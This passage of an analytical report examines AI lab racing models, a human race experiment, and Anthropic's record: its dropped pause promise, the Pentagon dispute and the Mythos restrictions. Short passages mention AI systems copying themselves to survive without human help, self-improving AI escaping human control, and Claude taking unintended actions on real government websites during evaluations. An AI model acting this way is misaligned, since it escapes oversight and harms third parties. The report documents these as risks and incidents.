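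| What the labs do | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab racing for its own payoff accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the total danger over the takeoff period, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that maximizes the three labs' combined expected payoff, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough. Most of the difference arises because a lab that gets ahead takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the prize.

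These figures describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculates how much they must care about winning to make that choice. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4 percent, but the contest for the prize explains less of the gap. The model leaves out labs' income from customers along the way.

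### How much one lab can do alone

If one of Gan's three labs slows alone to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. They finish in about 20 months instead of 18, according to the model's formula for arrival dates. So the rivals mostly carry on, as labs predict when they argue for racing.

Yet the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point drop is only 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves, but it is large for one company. Gan's equations imply that about 14 of the 18 points come from the pausing lab's own system becoming less dangerous, and only about 4 from its rivals slowing down.

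When one lab slows down, its rivals won't necessarily do the same. Each rival becomes more likely to win, which gives it more to lose from a catastrophe, but a little more speed may also gain it more than before. Gan finds that a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if it is small. Gan's main example falls exactly on the boundary between the two cases. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, they think rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution.

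A pause helps so much in Gan's model because every lab is a separate source of danger. The argument for racing usually treats only the winner's system as dangerous. Take the earlier example of a lab with a 10 percent risk and a 30 percent chance of beating a rival with a 20 percent risk, and ignore any effect on speed. If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, the risk is 17 percent if the lab continues and 20 percent if it pauses, so it should continue. If both labs finish their systems and either could independently cause a catastrophe, the risk is 28 percent if the lab continues and still 20 percent if it pauses, so it should pause.

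Which assumption is better depends on what the first very powerful system can do. If it can stop other labs from building dangerous systems, or protect everyone from them, then how careful the winner is matters more than almost anything else. If several labs reach that level within months of each other and nobody can undo a catastrophe, each of them adds to the danger. Labs often release models of similar ability within a few months of each other, so the second assumption looks more realistic for now. A lab that expects AI to improve itself rapidly could reasonably expect this to change.

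In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask which of two competing developers should get cheaper computing power if the aim is to avoid a disaster. Each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. In their examples, the subsidized developer pays half as much for computing power as its rival.

Suppose two developers are racing, and one thinks safety is hard to achieve while the other thinks it is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the developer who thinks safety is hard, provided they disagree strongly. If they disagree only a little, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. If either developer can cause a disaster, even strong disagreement doesn't guarantee that subsidizing the more careful one is better.

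Carefulness can also mean expecting a disaster to do more harm. In that case, it is often safer to subsidize the less worried developer, because it is quick to skimp on safety when behind and has more to spend on safety when comfortably ahead. The more worried developer skimps less even when it is losing.

This complicates the argument that a careful lab has to stay ahead, because a pause gives the careless rival a lead, and the lead might make it less careless. But a pause differs from a subsidy, and neither developer in the model can leave the race. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computer on selected cases but didn't prove them in general. They note that a developer who cared only about safety would behave differently.

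### An experiment with people

Most of these models assume that labs calculate their best response to one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people do in a simple race. They analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

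Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned them more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds and could then end at any time, with the player in front winning 100 points. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

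The researchers predicted that people would be safer with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent one, and that people who generally avoid risk would make safer choices. They found no significant evidence for either prediction. They then looked for other patterns in the data, so the findings from that search are more tentative.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponent's choices. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. That would raise an even chance of choosing unsafe development to about 65 percent.

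The effect in the paper's title, "Falling behind drives unsafe development", is weaker, and the title is too strong for the evidence. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and 21 percent in another (*p* = 0.113). The first result barely meets the usual threshold for significance, and the second does not. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices, if anything.

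Players tended to copy each other, which gives some support to both sides. A careful lab might encourage its rivals to be careful, but a reckless lab might also make a careful one less careful. In the researchers' simplified model of the game, players could copy their opponent's last move. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, the only stable outcome was for players to start safe and then copy each other. At lower maximum risks, players did better by starting unsafe.

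This experiment doesn't capture what makes AI so difficult, which is that a catastrophe would hurt everyone. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The players were also strangers in a short game, with no customers, investors or staff. A useful follow-up would repeat it with a disaster that hurts every player and have one player announce a pause.

Labs' knowledge of each other's progress may matter too. *Information Hazards in AI Races* argues that competitors who discover that they are far apart will compete less, while those who discover that they are close will cut corners. If there are only two labs, a pause by the one behind should therefore lead the other to compete less. If there are five, the other four may still be close to each other and would have little reason to compete less.

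### Setting an example or adding a competitor

Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top," in which its rivals copy its safety practices. Dewatripont and Tirole give one reason this might happen. An owner who cuts corners to win customers does more harm if she takes them from a careful rival than from a careless one. So when prices are fixed, an owner with a conscience has more reason to be careful if her rivals are careful too. This reason does not apply to an owner who cares only about profit.

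Anthropic's safety policy may have encouraged other labs to adopt their own, but there are other possible explanations. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. However, the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, and the testing organization now called METR was promoting the same idea. The other labs may also have been responding to the same worrying evidence as Anthropic.

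The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds little evidence about how well these work over the long term.

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight. Agreement among such different companies suggests that these practices can spread, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. A rival could adopt all of Anthropic's tests and still launch a model while Anthropic was pausing.

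Better safety methods may encourage labs to go faster. In one version of Gan's model, safety research becomes 25 percent more productive at every lab. If the labs kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they spend more on capability research because racing has become less dangerous, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. The extra spending cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Spreading safety practices still helps in this example, but it makes each lab less likely to pause.

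However, every new lab gives the others another competitor. A lab's reputation for being careful can also attract money that might not otherwise have gone into the race. One commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls turning down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round. The commenter didn't want to suggest that starting another AI lab was good for safety, and suspected that Anthropic was inviting people worried about AI partly for their implicit endorsement.

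A pause would not necessarily undo the effects of a lab's arrival. Suppose Anthropic's founding brought frontier AI forward by a year. Its rivals have already hired more people, ordered more chips and learned what customers will pay for, and they would keep these gains if Anthropic stopped. Evidence that a lab should never have started is therefore weak evidence that it should stop now.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a new government project that put safety ahead of speed could make the race safer by offering a less dangerous route to powerful AI and leading private companies to be more cautious. A private lab founded to make AI safer is trying to do something similar, but it has to keep selling models to pay for its chips. Rivals have less reason to believe it will stay slow, and so less reason to slow down themselves.

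A careful lab's example seems to spread safety practices more than it slows rivals down. Adopting a new safety test costs a rival much less than a six-month delay, and it may also improve the product. Anthropic and its critics could therefore both be right when Anthropic says it has made other labs somewhat safer and the critics say it has made all labs faster. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

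### Measuring how rivals respond

A few cases have partly tested whether rivals fill the gap. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. That August, two graduate students built and released a model of the same size, and OpenAI released its own in November. Others filled this gap within six months, but GPT-2 was cheap to copy, and a frontier model now costs far more than two students could raise.

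Anthropic's decision not to release the first version of Claude in 2022 is closer to the present situation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and started the rush to sell chatbots. Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent the rush, though it may have delayed it by a few months. It couldn't have set much of an example because Anthropic hadn't announced it. Neither case involved a leading lab publicly stopping training and inviting its rivals to do the same.

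A better test would have forecasters regularly record when they expect each lab to release its next major model. If one lab then announced a three-month delay for safety reasons, researchers could compare its rivals' actual release dates with the forecasts. Suppose forecasters had expected the rivals to release in ten weeks on average. If the rivals released in seven, they were probably rushing to take advantage of the delay, and if they took thirteen, they may have been following the lab's example. Launches slip for many reasons, so a single delay would prove little, but a pattern across several would be informative.

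But release dates can mislead. A rival might launch a finished model early without speeding up its research, which would win it customers but might barely change the danger. The share of computing power that each lab spends on training and research would be a better measure, and Gan's prediction of a fall from 50 to 35 percent is specific enough to check. Labs keep these figures secret, so an outside auditor would probably have to collect them. The auditor should also check whether the pausing lab rents out its idle chips, since a rival could use them to go faster.

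To measure imitation, researchers could list specific safety practices, such as letting outsiders test a model before its release, and record when each lab adopted them. They would need to separate practices that a lab chose from those that a government had requested. If rivals adopted the voluntary ones soon after the first lab did, and sooner when that lab had publicized them, that would be good evidence for a race to the top. Researchers would also need to compare how many days and staff each lab gives to testing, because a rival can copy a published policy in a week without doing the work it describes.

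Researchers should also record what happens when a lab abandons a practice. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. If Anthropic's example influences other labs as much as it hopes, they should have become less willing to make such promises since then.

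## What labs have given up for safety so far

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle, and it dropped the promise in 2026. Labs have delayed models, refused business and allowed outside inspections. Some of these decisions were sacrifices, but others would have made sense for any careful company.

An act is good evidence of a safety mission if it cost the lab a lot, if fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or regulators doesn't explain it equally well, and if labs without a safety mission didn't do the same. Suppose 95 percent of labs that put safety first would test their models for knowledge of biological weapons, and so would 80 percent of labs that care only about profit, because they fear lawsuits. Learning that a lab runs these tests multiplies the odds that it puts safety first by only about 1.2. If 40 percent of the first group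 and 5 percent of the second would cancel a profitable product over a safety concern, a cancellation multiplies the odds by eight. (These percentages are illustrative.)

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk that someone would use it to cause a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

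Each level required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards in place. It would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model reached the dangerous level. If that warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training.

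Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It said that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that wouldn't make it acceptable for its own models to do so. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the pause was perhaps the most notable part.

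Anthropic gave up little for the promise in 2023, when none of its models had reached level 3. The promise probably helped the company straight away by reassuring people who might otherwise have refused to work for an AI lab or support one.

### How the promise changed

Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in stages. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception for rivals. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although the clause was in a footnote. The third version, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause.

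| Situation | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards aren't ready | Stop training or delay release | Stop training or delay release | Weigh the risks against the benefits and publish the reasoning |
| Rivals are careless | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency | May lower its own safeguards, but must admit the danger and press for regulation | No promise to delay |
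| Anthropic is clearly ahead | No special rule | No special rule | Delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it loses the lead |

The policy did force Anthropic to act once. In May 2025 the company applied level 3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. This was a precaution, since Anthropic couldn't show that the model would help them either. The safeguards include filters that check what users ask and what Claude answers. Earlier that year, Anthropic's researchers had reported that a test version of such filters raised the cost of running a model by about 24 percent.

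That was a real expense, but Anthropic (2026) later described the cost as reasonable, and some other companies have added similar filters. Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet that month. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company amended a footnote so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it turned most of the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

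Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is if it has, or is about to have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The second is if every rival with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were as good as theirs. Labs keep their best models secret for months, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence about them, which limits how often these promises apply.

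### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's main reason was the argument for racing, that if a careful lab stops alone, it only lets careless labs set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. The US government had become more interested in competing than in regulating. Some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

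Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of the policy, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the old policy was distorting the company's judgment. If staff declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, Anthropic would have to stop or slow down, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models hadn't crossed it, though he didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable call.

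This is a good argument against tying a huge penalty to an uncertain test. A researcher who can report a worrying result without shutting down the company is more likely to report it. But the pressure existed only because people at Anthropic dreaded a pause, which is the situation the promise was meant for. Karnofsky also wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. This is strong evidence against the optimistic view, because he is so senior at the lab with the best-known safety mission. He does think a pause by one lab could be right in some circumstances, which he describes in a private document.

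### Whether it broke its word

Critics mostly object to Anthropic having made the promise and to what it gained by making it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. When someone complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear."

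Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. He quotes a 2023 post by METR, the testing organization that helped develop the idea, which suggested that companies leave themselves room to continue if others rushed ahead. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes another description of such policies, in which companies promise to delay "if needed." The commenter admits that this doesn't explicitly mention pausing alone, but thinks it would be strange if the promise lapsed whenever other companies weren't delaying too. The texts give both sides some support, but Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause alone.

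In Glaeser and Shleifer's model of nonprofits, a commitment is valuable only if whoever makes it can't collect the benefits and then back out. Anthropic gained goodwill, and probably some recruits, from a promise it later withdrew. The next lab to consider such a promise should expect less in return, so it has less reason to make one.

Even so, Habryka and Mowshowitz both think Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy once it no longer meant to follow it. Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception that applied when rivals were careless, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much danger it was adding. But they also think a pause would have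 been a much more convincing warning than a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then justifies continuing.

### Racing or drifting

The change counts against the view that a safety mission makes a lab more willing to pause. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, which means the company withdrew the promise just as keeping it might have become expensive.

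It is harder to tell whether Anthropic believes the argument for racing or is drifting toward ordinary commercial behavior. Its official reasons match that argument almost word for word, but a drifting lab would presumably have given the same reasons, and Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month.

Promises that wouldn't slow a lab down are a better guide to its motives. A lab that loosens its rules only because of its rivals should be willing to tighten those that give rivals no advantage. Anthropic did some of this. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any decision to go ahead that it justifies mainly by the risks from rivals. In April 2026 it also let the trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

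Williams and Freund list promises that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice but didn't, such as to assign a minimum number of staff to its safety goals. They add that a company that blames a lack of coordination should be pushing harder for regulation.

Earlier in this report, three loosenings in a row gave an 85 percent chance that a lab is drifting. Anthropic's changes of October 2024, May 2025 and February 2026 could count as three loosenings. Using the same odds, the April 2026 change would lower the figure to about 54 percent. But this calculation gives a new power to request reviews the same weight as the promise to pause, and the two are plainly not equally important.

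### A slowdown if everyone agrees

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic said publicly that slowing AI development "would likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, according to Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, and warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors.

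A joint pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Anthropic thought that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mainly change who was in the lead, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). It said that its research arm would study how to make a joint slowdown work.

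This fits the argument for racing very well. A lab that cares about safety should want a pause if its rivals stop too, because they then can't take advantage of it. But the proposal is weak evidence of a mission, because the lab gives up almost nothing unless the others agree. A purely commercial lab might also propose it. Anthropic had just become the most valuable AI lab, and a general pause would preserve its lead. Nolan reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially for its stock market listing a week earlier, and that some observers suspected it of stirring up excitement. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused it of using regulation to slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies.

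Willison quotes a more demanding test suggested by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. The lab with the best model would stop using it for frontier AI research but let everyone else use it. Howard, who opposes slowing AI down, complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite. His plan would certainly be a sacrifice for the leader, but it would help careless labs catch up, which Anthropic says it is trying to avoid.

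Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might also prevent a joint pause, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking that law. A government could presumably remove this obstacle. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Meta is an ordinary company without a safety mission, so support for a joint slowdown doesn't distinguish mission-driven labs from the rest.

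### Models that labs held back

Anthropic's decision not to release the first Claude in 2022 is better evidence than either of its statements. The company gave up a chance to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT. Because it didn't announce the decision, it can't have been seeking publicity at the time.

Google, which had no special legal form, also held back a chatbot. It demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't open it to the public. Two of the engineers behind its chatbot research left that year, reportedly in frustration, to start their own company. Google had a valuable search business to protect and risked a lot if a chatbot said something offensive. Anthropic had no such business, so safety is a more convincing explanation for why it held back its own chatbot, although it was also a tiny company that may not have been ready to serve millions of users.

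OpenAI's delays for safety have cost it little revenue. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, using part of that time for safety work. The wait hardly held back its business, because it launched ChatGPT with an older model in the meantime. In July 2025 it postponed a downloadable model, saying it needed more safety tests, and released it in early August. That delay cost little revenue because OpenAI was going to give the model away. The caution was still sensible, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

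The largest restriction so far is probably on Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. *When AI builds itself* reports that in its first weeks the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. In June 2026 only a small number of vetted organizations could use it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. By November Anthropic was selling its best model to the public with extra safeguards and offering a less restricted version to approved organizations.

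Anthropic must have given up a lot of sales in those months, though it hasn't given a figure. But selling a powerful hacking tool to the public would also have risked lawsuits and a confrontation with the government.

Anthropic kept using Mythos itself, so the restriction also wasn't a pause. In a March 2026 survey of 130 of its research staff, the typical respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos as without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The company protected the public from the model's hacking abilities while using the model to build the next one faster. That fits the argument for racing better than the view that a mission makes a lab more willing to stop.

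### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic took its most expensive stand on principle. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current AI wasn't reliable enough for such weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk.

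The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, less than 2 percent of the roughly $14 billion a year that Anthropic was then taking in. The label could do much more damage by driving away companies that did business with the military. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

This refusal comes closest to meeting the standard. The cost was large, and regulation can't explain the decision because the government was demanding the opposite. Publicity partly explains it, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's app rankings within days, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said it contained similar limits.

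OpenAI's deal also shows that another company was ready to supply the military. Anthropic refused even though, by replacement logic, its refusal achieved little. It had just used much the same logic to explain why it wouldn't promise to pause. Anthropic could reply that a pause would make its research fall behind in a way that losing a customer doesn't. That distinction is fair, but it also means that the refusal is little evidence of whether Anthropic would give up its place at the frontier.

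The headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* links the end of the pledge to the Pentagon's threats. The timing is probably a coincidence, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year. Mowshowitz strongly criticized the new policy, but he gives Anthropic credit for its dispute with the Pentagon. He has more hope for a lab that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take one later.

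### Inspectors and safer tests

Two of Anthropic's decisions in October 2026 were useful but are weaker evidence that the company will give things up for safety. On October 9 it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension probably makes the tests less realistic and slows some of the work, but almost any company would have done the same after its software interfered with government websites. The suspension also restricted how Anthropic tests its models rather than how quickly it develops them.

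On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other groups. The four groups can also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Inspectors cost a lab little money, but they may publish something embarrassing. Karnofsky notes that a company would struggle to answer an unfair reviewer without revealing its secrets. But the White House accord that both labs signed in September calls for outside audits, so political pressure is another plausible reason why they let inspectors in. The inspectors' access may matter more later, if it makes a dangerous result harder to hide.

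### Labs without a safety mission

Moonshot, a Chinese lab with no safety mission, also gave up some performance to reduce misuse. Before releasing its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot kept more than four-fifths of the improvement.

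Few customers choose a model for its ability to attack computers, so the lower score probably didn't lose Moonshot much business. The company may also have wanted to avoid trouble with regulators or foreign customers. The same reasons would explain a small sacrifice by Anthropic or OpenAI equally well, so similar decisions by mission-driven labs are less impressive than they would otherwise be, though still just as useful.

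Google DeepMind is harder to compare because it has a mission but no legal structure to protect it. It has published a safety framework much like Anthropic's. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both companies have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Anthropic's trust and its status as a public benefit corporation may make it more willing to pause, but the two leaders' statements don't yet show a difference.

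### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published the MisAnthropic Statement. They wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The center, a nonprofit that organized the statement, also criticized Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. It had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

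Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signers included Nobel and Turing Prize winners. They also included the entrepreneur known as Beff Jezos, a leader of a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. People who think Anthropic is moving too fast and people who think it wants to hold everyone else back can both sign such a statement, so the number of signatures doesn't measure support for a pause.

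Anthropic says that taking safety seriously makes an enormous difference to how AI turns out, and that the company has done so from the start. Amodei said this at the listing the next day, according to NPR. Critics say that Anthropic isn't safe, while Anthropic argues that the world is safer with it at the frontier than without it. Both could be true, since the two claims partly answer different questions. The critics are right that Anthropic warns about a technology while racing to build it, and that is also what a worried lab would do if it accepted the argument for racing.

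### Too few labs and too few tests

With so few labs, even a perfect match between having a safety mission and pausing would prove little. Suppose two of five labs had a safety mission, and only those two paused. If two labs had paused for reasons unrelated to the mission, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that they were the two with the mission. The real record is much less tidy, since OpenAI and Anthropic often behave differently from each other, and Google and Moonshot have sometimes behaved like them.

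The labs also differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what caused a given decision. Anthropic's founders, staff, customers and legal form are all unusual, and any of these could explain its refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Outsiders mostly see the decisions that labs choose to announce, so they may not know when a lab has canceled a dangerous project or ignored a warning.

No lab has publicly concluded that its own models were too dangerous and then had to choose whether to pause. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he didn't think the catastrophic risk from current systems was high. If he was right, Anthropic's mission did not yet require a pause, so the fact that it hadn't paused isn't evidence that it never would. Mowshowitz, who expects Anthropic to carry on almost regardless of the risk, has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for a long time despite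 serious harm to itself.
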